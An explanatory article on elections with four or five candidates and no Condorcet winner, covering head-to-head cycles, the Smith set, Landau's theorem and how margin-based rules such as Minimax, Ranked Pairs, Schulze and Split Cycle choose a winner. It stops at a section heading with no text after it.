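# When no candidate wins every head-to-head match: elections with four or five candidates and no Condorcet winner

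## What is a head-to-head cycle, and when does it rule out a Condorcet winner?

In an election with ranked ballots, each voter ranks the candidates in order of preference, and a voting rule uses these rankings to choose a winner. One long-standing approach is to compare the candidates two at a time. A candidate who would beat each rival in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), who argued for electing such candidates in a 1785 essay on probability and majority decisions. Ramon Llull had proposed voting by pairwise majorities about five centuries earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Condorcet also described how majority preferences among three or more candidates can form a cycle, in which case there may be no Condorcet winner.

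The appeal of comparing candidates in pairs comes from two-candidate elections. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when voters change their minds. An election with three or more candidates involves several two-way contests, and May's theorem does not cover how to combine their results.

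### From ballots to matches

The ballot ABC, which ranks A first and C last, contains three comparisons: A above B, A above C and B above C. A ranking of n candidates contains n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is six for four candidates and ten for five. Nobody has to vote more than once, because officials can use the same ballots for every head-to-head match. For the match between A and B, they count the ballots that rank A above B and those that rank B above A. The candidate with the larger count wins, and the difference between the counts is the margin.

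Many real ballots leave some candidates unranked. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) treats those candidates as tied at the bottom of the voter's list. Such a ballot counts for every ranked candidate against every unranked one, and for neither side in a match between two unranked candidates.

Condorcet worked through two small elections by this method, and Barnett, in *The French Connection*, translates both. Each has 60 voters. In each, A has 23 first choices, B has 19 and C has 18. The elections differ only in the lower places:

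| Ranking | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 23 |
| ACB | 23 | 0 |
| BAC | 0 | 2 |
| BCA | 19 | 17 |
| CAB | 2 | 10 |
| CBA | 16 | 8 |

In the first election, C beats A by 37 to 23, a margin of 14, and beats B by 41 to 19, a margin of 22. C is the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first choices. A has the most first choices and would win if only those were counted, but A also loses to B by 25 to 35. That makes A the Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head match.

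In the second election, B beats C by 42 to 18, C beats A by 35 to 25, and A beats B by 33 to 27. Every candidate loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner. The first choices are identical in the two elections, so it is impossible to tell from first choices alone which election has a Condorcet winner.

### How consistent voters produce a circle

The smallest example has three voters, with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third voters rank A above B, the first and second rank B above C, and the second and third rank C above A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A circle of wins like this is called a cycle. Whichever candidate is elected, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate.

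Each of these voters ranks the candidates in order, so anyone who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Majority preferences can still form a cycle, because a different set of voters makes up the majority in each match. Only the first voter belongs to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C. That voter ranks A above C, but the other two rank C above A and outvote the first. Any two majorities of the same electorate must overlap, but the overlap can be small, and only the voters in it must rank A above C.

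In a three-way cycle, the winning side's share of the vote, averaged over the three matches, cannot exceed two-thirds. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, use the fact that any ranking fits either one or two of the three wins. An electorate of n voters can therefore supply at most 2n of the 3n votes cast in the three matches. Three bare majorities need only a little more than 1.5n, so a cycle is possible. The three-voter example reaches the two-thirds limit exactly. In Condorcet's second election, 50 voters have rankings that fit two of the wins and 10 have rankings that fit one, which makes 110 supporting votes out of a possible 120. A unanimous win can never be part of a three-way cycle, because it would leave at most n supporting votes for the other two wins, which together need more than n.

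Condorcet saw part of this. In Barnett's translation, his essay gives two conditions under which the contradictions disappear. The first is to accept only results with a margin of a third of the votes, which is equivalent to the two-thirds ceiling, although strictly the margin must exceed a third to exclude the three-voter example. The second is that some candidate has more than half of the first choices. With three candidates, this rules out a cycle because the majority's favourite wins every match and the other two have only one match between them. With four, the majority's favourite still wins every match, but the other three can form a cycle.

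### Harmless cycles and harmful ones

Suppose three voters cast the ballots BACD, CADB and DABC. B, C and D form a cycle in which B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each by two to one. But A, whom every voter ranks second, also beats each of them by two to one, so A is the Condorcet winner despite having no first choices. The cycle among the other three doesn't affect who wins, though it would matter if someone wanted a full order of finish or needed a replacement for A.

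If A moves down one place on each ballot, the ballots become BCAD, CDAB and DBAC. The cycle among B, C and D is unchanged, but A now loses to all three by two to one. Every candidate has at least one loss, so there is no Condorcet winner. With four candidates, a three-way cycle rules out a Condorcet winner unless the fourth candidate beats all three in the cycle.

The connection between cycles and Condorcet winners runs fully in one direction only. If there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle somewhere. To find it, start from any candidate, move to someone who beats that candidate, then to someone who beats the new one, and carry on. Every candidate has a loss, so the walk never stops, and with finitely many candidates it must eventually return to one it has already passed. The converse fails as soon as there are four candidates. Condorcet counted 64 possible sets of results for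 four candidates, two for each of the six matches, and found 24 of them free of contradiction, one for each way of ordering four names. Of the 40 that contain a cycle, eight are harmless, since there are four choices for the candidate on top and two directions in which the other three can go round. (These are counts of logical possibilities. They are no guide to how often each occurs.)

If every candidate has lost a match, recounting the same ballots can find a Condorcet winner only by correcting an error in the first count, such as a close match recorded as a loss instead of a win. A runoff between two of the candidates does not help either if preferences stay the same, because it repeats a match already counted. In the three-voter example, a runoff between A and B elects A, but the second and third voters still prefer C to A. When there is no Condorcet winner, a voting rule needs another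 way to choose, such as comparing how many matches each candidate won or how large the losses were. This part of a voting rule is called its completion rule.

### The Smith set and the Condorcet loser

Even without a Condorcet winner, the head-to-head results usually rule out some candidates. The Smith set is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. When there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate alone is the Smith set. With the ballots BCAD, CDAB and DBAC, the Smith set is B, C and D, and A is the Condorcet loser. A Condorcet loser is never in the Smith set, because removing a candidate who loses to everyone leaves a smaller group whose members still beat everyone outside it.

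There is always exactly one Smith set. Suppose there were two groups whose members beat all outsiders, and neither group contained the other. Then some candidate X would be only in the first group and some candidate Y only in the second. X would have to beat Y, because Y is outside the first group, and Y would have to beat X, because X is outside the second. That is impossible, so one of any two such groups must contain the other, and the smallest of them all is the Smith set.

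You can find the Smith set by starting with a candidate who has the most wins, adding everyone who beats a member of the group, and repeating until there is nobody left to add. If three voters cast the ballots ABCD, BCDA and DABC, then A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Starting from A, you add D, who beats A, and then B and C, who beat D. The Smith set therefore contains all four candidates, who form a cycle from A to B to C to D and back to A. There is no Condorcet loser, because each candidate wins at least one match.

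Membership in the Smith set is a fairly weak recommendation. In this last example, all three voters rank B above C, yet C is in the set because C beats D, who beats A, who beats B. The Smith set gives a reason to pass over the candidates it excludes, but it doesn't help in choosing among its members.

### Why no pattern can be dismissed

A complete record of who beats whom, with no tied matches, is called a tournament. McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that every tournament, however awkward its combination of wins and losses, is the result of some set of ranked ballots.

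The proof shows how to build a set of ballots that produces the pattern. Suppose there are four candidates and A must beat B. Adding the ballots ABCD and DCAB puts A ahead of B by two votes, because both rank A above B. It leaves the margins in the other five matches unchanged, because the two ballots rank every other pair in opposite orders. For example, the first has C above D and the second has D above C. Doing the same for each pair, in whichever direction the pattern requires, produces the whole pattern with n(n − 1) ballots for n candidates, which is 12 for four candidates and 20 for five.

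Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan report that three voters are enough to produce any pattern of head-to-head wins and losses among up to seven candidates, but not every pattern among eight. Three voters can therefore produce every possible pattern in an election with four or five candidates. Their companion paper, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), shows that five voters are enough for every pattern among up to twelve candidates.

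Many voting rules also use the margins, and Debord (1987) proved the corresponding result for them in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*. Any set of margins can arise from complete rankings, provided the margins are all odd or all even. This condition is necessary because, if every voter ranks every candidate, the two sides of each match add up to the total number of voters. The margins are therefore all odd if the number of voters is odd, and all even otherwise. McGarvey's recipe can be extended to produce any margins that meet this condition. For example, three copies of the pair of ballots above give A a margin of 6 over B. For odd margins, we start with any single ballot, which changes each margin by one, so the changes still needed are all even. Holliday notes that the restriction applies only to complete rankings; if voters may leave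 candidates unranked, odd and even margins can occur together.

A voting rule therefore needs an answer for every pattern of losses and every arrangement of margins. If a rule behaves badly in some configuration, its defenders may be able to say that the configuration is rare, but they cannot say that it is impossible. Adding more voters does not rule out these cases either. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) proves that if every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely, then each tournament, combined with any ordering of its margins from largest to smallest, keeps a positive probability however large the electorate grows. Real voters do not choose rankings at random, and real elections seldom lack a Condorcet winner, but this is an empirical finding about voters and candidates that could not be derived from a theorem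 about ballots.

Ties are the only match results that it is reasonable to set aside, which leaves every match with one winner and one loser. A tie requires exactly as many ballots with A above B as with B above A. This is common in a committee of six, and a committee's rules should provide for it. Among many thousands of voters, a tie is possible but extremely unlikely, as Holliday observes in making the same simplification. Setting ties aside also removes a small disagreement over terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts anyone who beats or at least ties with every rival as a Condorcet winner, which without ties is the same as requiring the winner to beat every rival.

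## How many losses must four or five candidates share?

If no head-to-head match is tied, each has exactly one loser, so the total number of losses equals the number of matches. Four candidates share six losses, and five share ten. The ballots determine how the losses are divided among the candidates, but the total stays the same even if voters leave some candidates unranked.

### Four candidates, six losses

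There are six head-to-head matches among four candidates, so there can be at most six losses. If every candidate had two or more losses, there would be at least eight, so at least one candidate always has no more than one loss. Holliday uses this fact to define a voting rule for four-candidate elections. It also helps check arithmetic, because a results sheet that shows all four candidates with two losses must contain a mistake.

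If there is no Condorcet winner, each of the four candidates has at least one loss, which accounts for four of the six losses. The other two go either to the same candidate, who then has three, or to two different candidates, who then have two each. The losses are therefore either 1, 1, 1, 3 or 1, 1, 2, 2.

Each of these lists allows only one pattern of results, apart from the candidates' names. If the losses are 1, 1, 1 and 3, one candidate loses to all the others. The other three each lose once, and those losses must come from the matches among themselves. Each of the three therefore wins one of those matches and loses one, which makes a three-way cycle above a loser.

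The list 1, 1, 2, 2 always gives the four-way cycle. Let A and B be the candidates with one loss, named so that A beats B. That is B's only loss, so B beats C and D. A's only loss must be to C or D, and we can choose the names so that it is to D. Then A beats C. C's two losses are therefore to A and B, so C beats D. The cycle is that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and in the other two matches A beats C and B beats D.

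Three candidates tie for the most wins in the three-way cycle above a loser, and two tie in the four-way cycle, with two wins each in both cases. So whenever four candidates have no Condorcet winner, there is a tie for the most wins, and a rule that elects the candidate with the most wins needs a tie-break. A candidate with more wins than each of the other three is therefore the Condorcet winner.

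Each candidate in the tie would be the Condorcet winner if one result were reversed, but a cycle can remain among the other candidates. If A had beaten D in the four-way cycle, A would have won every match and the results would follow the order ABCD. If B had beaten A instead, B would have won every match, but A, C and D would still form a cycle below B. C and D would each need two results reversed to become the Condorcet winner.

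### A four-way cycle from three ballots

The ballots ABCD, BCDA and DABC, used earlier as an example of a Smith set containing everyone, produce the four-way cycle. The table shows which candidate each voter prefers in each match.

| Match | ABCD | BCDA | DABC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| A against C | A | C | A | A wins 2–1 |
| A against D | A | D | D | D wins 2–1 |
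| B against C | B | B | B | B wins 3–0 |
| B against D | B | B | D | B wins 2–1 |
| C against D | C | C | D | C wins 2–1 |

A and B have two wins and one loss each, and C and D have one win and two losses each. A lost only to D, and B lost only to A.

One of the wins in this cycle, B's over C, is unanimous, which would be impossible in a three-way cycle. The pattern also contains two three-way cycles, one among A, B and D and the other among A, C and D. Together they include every match except the one between B and C.

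Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan point out that three voters must split two to one in every match of a three-way cycle, because the winning side's average share across the cycle cannot exceed two-thirds. The match between B and C is the only one of the six that isn't part of such a cycle, so it is the only one that three voters could settle unanimously. The ballots ABCD, DABC and CBDA produce the same six winners with every match, even B against C, ending two to one.

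### The four types

Two sets of results are of the same type if renaming the candidates turns one into the other. With four candidates there are only four types, and each has a different win record, which lists the number of wins each candidate has, from most to fewest. (Mathematicians call this a score sequence and usually write it from fewest to most.) *Tournament score sequences, Erdős-Ginzburg-Ziv numbers, and the Lévy-Khintchine method* (2024) gives the same four records, as 0123, 0222, 1113 and 1122.

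| Win record | Losses | Pattern | Labelled versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Full order with no cycle | 24 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 2, 2 | Condorcet winner above a three-way cycle | 8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | Three-way cycle above a loser | 8 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | Four-way cycle | 24 |

The last column gives the number of different sets of results that come from assigning the candidates' names to each pattern, and it agrees with Harrison-Trainor's count. For the four-way cycle, there are 12 ways to choose the two candidates with one loss and decide which of them beats the other. Either of the remaining two candidates can then be the one who beats the winner of that match, which makes 24 sets of results.

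Of the 64 labelled results, 32 have a Condorcet winner and 32 do not. Any of the four candidates can be the Condorcet winner. That candidate wins all three of their matches, and the other three matches can each go either way, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 results with a Condorcet winner.

The two middle rows have the same count because reversing every ballot turns one into the other. Every match would go the other way, so a Condorcet winner above a three-way cycle would become a Condorcet loser below one. Each labelled version of a harmless cycle therefore has a mirror image that leaves the election without a Condorcet winner. The same reversal turns a four-way cycle into another four-way cycle, and a full order into the opposite order.

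Like Condorcet's counts, these are not probabilities, because even when voters rank the candidates at random, results without a cycle occur much more often than their share of the 64.

### Five candidates can all have two losses

Five candidates play ten matches. Three losses each would require fifteen matches, so at least one candidate always has two losses or fewer. All five candidates lose exactly two matches each when three voters cast the ballots ABCDE, DEABC and CEBDA.

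| Candidate | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | D, E |
| B | C, D | E, A |
| C | D, E | A, B |
| D | E, A | B, C |
| E | A, B | C, D |

If you write the five letters clockwise around a circle, each candidate beats the next two and loses to the two after that. Every match ends two to one. For example, the first two voters rank A above B, and the last two rank D above A. Three voters can produce this pattern only if every match ends two to one, because each of the ten matches belongs to some three-way cycle.

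If every name moves one place around the circle, all ten results stay the same. A rule that treats candidates alike and uses only who won each match must therefore declare a five-way tie. The margins in this small example are also equal, so a rule that treats candidates alike can't use them to break the tie. In a large electorate the margins would almost certainly differ, and a rule could use the differences.

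This is also the only pattern in which five candidates have two losses each. Any candidate can be called A. A beats two others, labelled B and C so that B beats C, and loses to the remaining two, labelled D and E so that D beats E. C has lost to A and B, so C beats D and E. E has then lost to C and D, so E beats A and B. B has lost to A and E, so B beats D. That settles all ten matches and gives the circle above. The other four candidates can take the roles of B, C, D and E in 24 ways, so the pattern has 24 labelled versions.

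If one of the five withdraws, a four-way cycle remains. Suppose E, who beat A and B, withdraws. A and B now have one loss each, while C and D still have two, so A and B are ahead even though no voter has changed their mind about any of the four. If C had withdrawn instead, D and E would be ahead. So when a candidate withdraws, it helps exactly the two whom that candidate beat.

With four candidates, at least one always either is the Condorcet winner or would be if one result were reversed. In this five-candidate pattern, every candidate would need two results reversed. This matters for rules that break ties for most wins by comparing losses. When there is no Condorcet winner among four candidates, each leader has only one loss to compare, but with five a leader may have two, so the rule must specify which one counts.

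### The other patterns for five candidates

The method that worked for four candidates also lists the possibilities for five. If nobody is unbeaten, each candidate has one loss and there are five more to hand out. Nobody can take more than three of these, because nobody plays more than four matches. Five can be divided into parts no larger than three in only five ways: 3 + 2, 3 + 1 + 1, 2 + 2 + 1, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The losses must therefore be one of these lists:

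- 1, 1, 1, 3, 4
- 1, 1, 2, 2, 4
- 1, 1, 2, 3, 3
- 1, 2, 2, 2, 3
- 2, 2, 2, 2, 2

All five lists can occur. Three candidates have a single loss in the first list, two in the second and third, one in the fourth and none in the last. There can never be more than three, however many candidates take part. Four candidates with one loss each would have four losses in total, but the six matches among them would produce six.

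If there is a Condorcet winner, the other four candidates can form any of the four-candidate patterns, which adds four more win records, for a total of nine. These nine records cover 12 types, because two of them each cover more than one. The numbers of labelled versions again come from Harrison-Trainor.

| Win record | Types | Labelled versions | Three-way cycles | Condorcet winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
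| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 120 | 0 | Yes |
| 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 40 | 1 | Yes |
| 4, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 40 | 1 | Yes |
| 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 120 | 2 | Yes |
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 40 | 1 | No |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 120 | 2 | No |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 240 | 3 | No |
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 280 | 4 | No |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 24 | 5 | No |

The number of three-way cycles depends only on how many matches each candidate wins. In any group of three candidates, either one beats both of the others or the three form a cycle. A candidate with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 groups. Five candidates make ten groups of three, so the number of cycles is ten minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all five candidates. If every candidate has two wins, each beats both of the others in one group, and the remaining five groups are cycles. Among the patterns without a Condorcet winner, the number of cycles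 rises as the candidates share the losses more evenly.

The first two five-candidate patterns without a Condorcet winner come from adding a candidate who loses to everybody to each of the two four-candidate patterns that lack one. A three-way cycle above a loser becomes 3, 3, 3, 1, 0, in which the three candidates in the cycle all beat the other two. A four-way cycle becomes 3, 3, 2, 2, 0. In the remaining six patterns, every candidate has at least one win and at least one loss.

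*Counting tournament score sequences* (Claesson, Dukes and colleagues, 2022) uses the record 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, which two types share, to show that a win record does not always determine the results. In one type, the results follow the order ABCDE except that E beats A, so reversing that one match would remove every cycle. In the other type, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while C beats D, D beats E and E beats C. A and B both beat D and E. The two cycles share candidate C but no match, so at least two results would have to be reversed to remove every cycle.

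With the record 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, one candidate has more wins than anyone else but is not the Condorcet winner, which cannot happen with four candidates. This record has three types. In the first, the leader loses to the candidate with one win. In the second, the leader loses to a candidate with two wins, who loses to the candidate with one win. In the third, the leader also loses to a candidate with two wins, but the candidate with one win beats one of the other two candidates with two wins.

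The first of these, and the oddest, arises from the ballots ABCDE, DBEAC and CEADB, in which every match ends two to one. A beats B, C and D, who form a cycle. All three of them beat E, but E beats A. A rule that counts wins would elect A without a tie-break, although two of the three voters prefer E to A and E loses to everyone else. Those two voters have a real complaint, but electing E would give B, C and D a stronger one, since each of them beats E.

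Three of the eight types without a Condorcet winner therefore have a sole leader in wins, and five do not. Holliday also gives five. As another check, 320 of the 1,024 labelled versions have a Condorcet winner and 280 have the record 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, so 600 should have a sole leader. Malinovsky and Moon (2022) also get 600 in *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score*.

Malinovsky and Moon also prove that the share of labelled results with a sole leader approaches 100 per cent as the number of candidates grows. The share rises from 50 per cent for four candidates to 59 per cent for five and 63 per cent for six, then dips to 58 per cent for seven. The share with a Condorcet winner falls from 50 per cent for four candidates to 31 per cent for five and 19 per cent for six. With four candidates, a sole leader must be the Condorcet winner, but in large fields most labelled results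 have a sole leader who is not.

### Any number of candidates

With m candidates, there are m(m − 1)/2 losses, an average of (m − 1)/2 each. At least one candidate must be at or below the average, and losses are whole numbers, so that candidate has at most (m − 1)/2 losses, rounded down. This limit is one loss for three or four candidates, two for five or six, and three for seven or eight.

No stronger guarantee is possible, because the patterns described in *Landau's Theorem Revisited Again* (Reid and Santana, 2015) reach the limit for every number of candidates m. If m is odd, the candidates form a circle in which each beats the next (m − 1)/2, so each has exactly (m − 1)/2 losses. If m is even, the pattern is the circle for m + 1 candidates with one removed. Half of the remaining candidates have m/2 losses and the other half have one fewer. The five-candidate circle and the four-way cycle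 are the cases m = 5 and m = 4.

The limit concerns only the candidate with the fewest losses. Landau's theorem, from 1953, covers the whole list. Claesson and colleagues trace it to a study of pecking orders, in which the contestants were chickens. List the candidates' wins from fewest to most. The theorem gives two conditions, and a list of whole numbers is a possible record exactly when it meets both:

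1. For every k, the k smallest numbers add up to at least k(k − 1)/2.
2. All m numbers together add up to exactly m(m − 1)/2.

The conditions are necessary because any k candidates play k(k − 1)/2 matches among themselves, and one of them wins each match. Even the k candidates with the fewest wins must therefore have at least k(k − 1)/2 wins between them.

For five candidates, the minimum running totals are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the last one must be exact. Take the record 3, 3, 2, 1, 1. Written from fewest to most it is 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, with running totals 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10. None is too small and the last is exactly ten, so the record is possible. Now try 4, 4, 1, 1, 0. It also adds up to ten, and nobody has more than four wins. But its running totals begin 0, 1, 2, and the third should be at least 3. The three weakest candidates play three matches against each other and have only two wins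 to show for them, so the record is impossible. (The other end of the list gives the same verdict, since two candidates cannot both win every match.)

The harder half of the theorem is proving that every list that passes the test can occur. Reid and Santana survey more than a dozen proofs and add their own. Their proof moves one win from a candidate with the most to a candidate with the fewest, and repeats this until the numbers are as equal as possible. Starting from 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, this gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, then 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, and finally 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. The circle shows that the last list is possible. The proof must then retrace the steps to show that the first list is possible too.

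We start with the circle in which A beats B and C, B beats C and D, and so on. We then reverse D's win over A and E's win over B, which makes the record 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 from A to E. Now C must gain a win and E must lose one. C already beats E, so reversing their match would do the opposite. Instead, we reverse E's win over A and A's win over C. A gains one win and loses another, so the record becomes 3, 3, 3, 1, 0, as required.

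The same trick works for every list that meets Landau's conditions. After a levelling step, every running total before the last exceeds the minimum, so a chain of wins leads from any candidate to any other. Reversing every win in the chain takes one win from the candidate at its start, gives one to the candidate at its end, and leaves everyone else's number of wins unchanged.

A win record contains less of the information in the results as the number of candidates grows. With five candidates, there are nine records for 12 types. With eleven, Claesson and colleagues count 4,639 records, while Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan give about 900 million types.

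A record always determines the size of the Smith set, however. If the k weakest candidates, where k is less than m, have exactly k(k − 1)/2 wins in total, all of those wins come from matches among themselves, so none of the k has beaten anyone outside the group. Every other candidate therefore beats all of them, and the Smith set excludes them. The Smith set consists of the candidates who remain after the largest such group is removed.

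For 3, 3, 3, 1, 0, the running totals from the bottom are 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10. The first two equal the minimum, so two candidates drop out and the Smith set is the three-way cycle. For 3, 3, 2, 2, 0, only the first and last totals equal the minimum, so the Smith set has four members. The other three records without a Condorcet winner exceed the minimum at every step before the last, so all five candidates belong to the Smith set. These three records cover six of the eight types, and in those six, restricting the choice to the Smith set eliminates nobody.

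## How do rules that compare the sizes of losses choose?

A record of who beat whom doesn't show whether a candidate lost by two votes or two thousand. Many voting rules also use the margins, on the view that a narrow majority against a candidate is a weaker objection than a large one. Most of these rules elect the same person when there are three candidates, but they can elect different people when there are four.

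### Condorcet's rule for three candidates

In Condorcet's second election, B beat C by a margin of 24, C beat A by 10, and A beat B by 6. No order of finish agrees with all three results. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) quotes Condorcet's solution: keep the two results with the largest majorities and give up the third. Without A's win over B, the order is B, C, A, and B wins. Each candidate in a three-way cycle has exactly one loss, so the rule elects the candidate with the smallest loss.

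Brandt and colleagues show that Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze's beat-path rule, Kemeny's rule and Split Cycle, all defined below, always agree with Condorcet's rule when there are three candidates. Black's rule also uses margins but can disagree. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the highest total margin, counting losses as negative. If A beats B by 12, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 10, Condorcet's rule elects A, who has the smallest loss, but Black's rule elects B, whose total is 8 (20 − 12), against 2 for A.

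Two recent theorems support Condorcet's choice. Both use a condition called positive involvement, which says that adding voters who rank a winning candidate first should not make that candidate lose. Suppose a rule elected C in Condorcet's second election, and then seven more voters arrived with the ballot CBA. They would cut B's margin over C from 24 to 17 and turn A's win over B by 6 into a win for B by 1. B would then be the Condorcet winner, so any rule that elects Condorcet winners would have to switch to B, and the seven voters would have made their favourite, C, lose by voting.

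This argument does not exclude A. A lost to C by 10 and C lost to B by 24, so extra ACB ballots would put A ahead of C long before they put C ahead of B. Brandt and colleagues exclude A with a stronger condition, that voters should never get a worse result by voting than by staying at home (a violation is called the no-show paradox). Suppose a rule had elected A, alone or in a tie with B, and eight voters then arrived with the ballot CAB. The margins would become 14 for A over B, 16 for B over C and 18 for C over A. The earlier argument now excludes A, because 17 more ACB ballots would make C the Condorcet winner, and C, because 15 more CBA ballots would make B the Condorcet winner. The rule must therefore elect B, whom the eight newcomers rank last, so they would have done better to stay at home.

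The general theorem is that, with three candidates, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, avoids the no-show paradox and gives the same result when every ballot is doubled must choose from the candidates with the smallest loss. In *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, Holliday and Pacuit (2023) reach the same conclusion from May's conditions for two candidates, positive involvement, two technical conditions about copying ballots, and a condition about spoilers. Under the spoiler condition, if A would be the only winner without B, and A beats B, then B's entry should not make a third candidate win.

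Someone who rejects one of these conditions can reject the conclusion, and Holliday and Pacuit do not claim that their conditions are the best possible. The Borda count, which elects the candidate with the highest total of margins, meets all of them except the one about spoilers. But for anyone who wants to elect Condorcet winners, the case for electing the candidate with the smallest loss is strong when there are three candidates. Foley and Maskin proposed in 2024 that American general elections should have three finalists and use this rule.

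### Five rules and one set of margins

With four candidates, one candidate can have several losses, and one match can belong to several cycles, so the rule "elect the candidate with the smallest loss" can be extended in more than one natural way. The table gives two sets of margins for comparing these versions.

| Result | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 12 | 2 |
| A beats C | 6 | 12 |
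| B beats C | 10 | 6 |
| B beats D | 4 | 8 |
| C beats D | 2 | 10 |
| D beats A | 8 | 4 |

Both sets of margins give the four-way cycle, and each match has the same winner in both sets. All the margins are even, so by Debord's theorem there are ballots that produce each set.

**Minimax**, which Simpson and Kramer proposed separately, elects the candidate whose largest loss is smallest. The largest losses are 8 for A, 12 for B, 10 for C and 4 for D, so D wins. D's other loss, by 2, does not affect the result.

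CIVS, an online voting service that uses Minimax by default, justifies the rule on the grounds that its winner would need the fewest additional ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Each new ballot that ranks D first reduces both of D's losses by one, so D would need five. A would need nine, C eleven and B thirteen.

**Ranked Pairs**, devised by Tideman, goes through the results from the largest margin to the smallest. It keeps each result unless it would complete a cycle with results already kept. Here it keeps A over B (12), B over C (10) and D over A (8), which fixes the order as D, A, B, C. A over C (6) fits that order, so the rule keeps it. B over D (4) and C over D (2) contradict the order, so the rule drops them, and D wins.

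**Schulze's beat-path rule** compares chains of wins. A path from X to Y starts with a win by X and ends with a win over Y, and each candidate along the way beats the next. The strength of a path is the smallest margin in it. X defeats Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X, and a candidate whom nobody defeats in this sense wins. D has the stronger path against every rival:

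| Rival | Strongest path from D | Strength | Strongest path to D | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D beats A | 8 | A beats B, B beats D | 4 |
| B | D beats A, A beats B | 8 | B beats D | 4 |
| C | D beats A, A beats B, B beats C | 8 | C beats D | 2 |

D therefore defeats B and C under this rule despite losing to both of them head to head.

**Kemeny's rule** considers every possible ranking of the candidates, of which there are 24 for four candidates and 120 for five. For each ranking, it counts the pairs of candidates that each voter ranks in the opposite order, and adds up these counts across all voters. The candidate at the top of the ranking with the lowest total wins.

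If every voter ranks every candidate, the margins are enough to find this order. Suppose X beats Y by m among N voters. An order with X above Y disagrees with (N − m)/2 voters about this pair, and an order with Y above X disagrees with (N + m)/2. Reversing the majority result therefore adds m disagreements, so Kemeny's rule picks the order that reverses the smallest total margin. The order DABC reverses B over D and C over D, for a total of 4 + 2 = 6. The order ABCD reverses only D over A, but that margin is 8. The smallest total is 14 with B first and 20 with C first, so D wins again.

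Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, proposed a rule of that name with two steps. First, find the result with the smallest margin in each cycle. Then, after going through all the cycles, discard every result found in this way. Any candidate with no remaining loss is a winner. The first set of margins contains three cycles:

| Cycle | Margins | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats D, D beats A | 12, 4, 8 | B over D |
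| A beats C, C beats D, D beats A | 6, 2, 8 | C over D |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats A | 12, 10, 2, 8 | C over D |

Discarding B's and C's wins over D removes both of D's losses. A, B and C each still have at least one loss, so D is the only winner.

All five rules elect D, who has one win and two losses, whereas a rule that counts wins first would elect A or B. Which choice is better depends on how we measure closeness to being a Condorcet winner, and Holliday notes that different plausible measures lead to different results. D would need the fewest extra ballots to become a Condorcet winner. A and B would each need only one result to change, while D would need two. But A's one loss is by a margin of 8, which is larger than the margins of D's two losses combined.

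### Why the rules agreed, and how Kemeny's rule can differ

The five rules agree partly because of how they are defined. Holliday and Pacuit prove that the winners under Ranked Pairs and the beat-path rule are always among the Split Cycle winners, so when Split Cycle leaves only one candidate, the other two rules must elect that candidate.

X's loss to Y survives Split Cycle only if Y's margin of victory is larger than the strength of every path from X back to Y. When it does, the beat-path rule also counts X as defeated, because Y's direct win is already a stronger path than any from X to Y. Ranked Pairs must keep Y's win too, since it drops that win only if the results it has already kept include a path from X to Y in which every margin is at least as large as Y's.

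Kemeny's rule has no such guarantee. Suppose that in the first set A instead beats C by 2, B beats D by 6 and C beats D by 4. Both of D's losses are still smaller than A's loss of 8, and the other four rules still elect D. Kemeny's rule now elects A, because putting D first would overrule margins totalling 10, while putting A first would overrule only 8. Kemeny's rule adds margins together, so two moderate losses can outweigh one larger loss. The other four use only the order of the margins from largest to smallest, so they would give the same result whether the largest margin were 12 or 12,000.

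When voters leave candidates unranked, it also matters whether a loss is measured by its margin or by the winner's votes in favour. A win by 40 votes to 30 has a larger margin than a win by 51 to 49, but fewer votes in favour. CIVS uses margins in its version of Minimax and votes in favour in its version of Ranked Pairs. At least for Minimax, a good argument for margins is that the margin-based version never violates positive involvement, while Holliday and Pacuit give a three-candidate example in which the version based on votes in favour does.

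### The same wins with different margins

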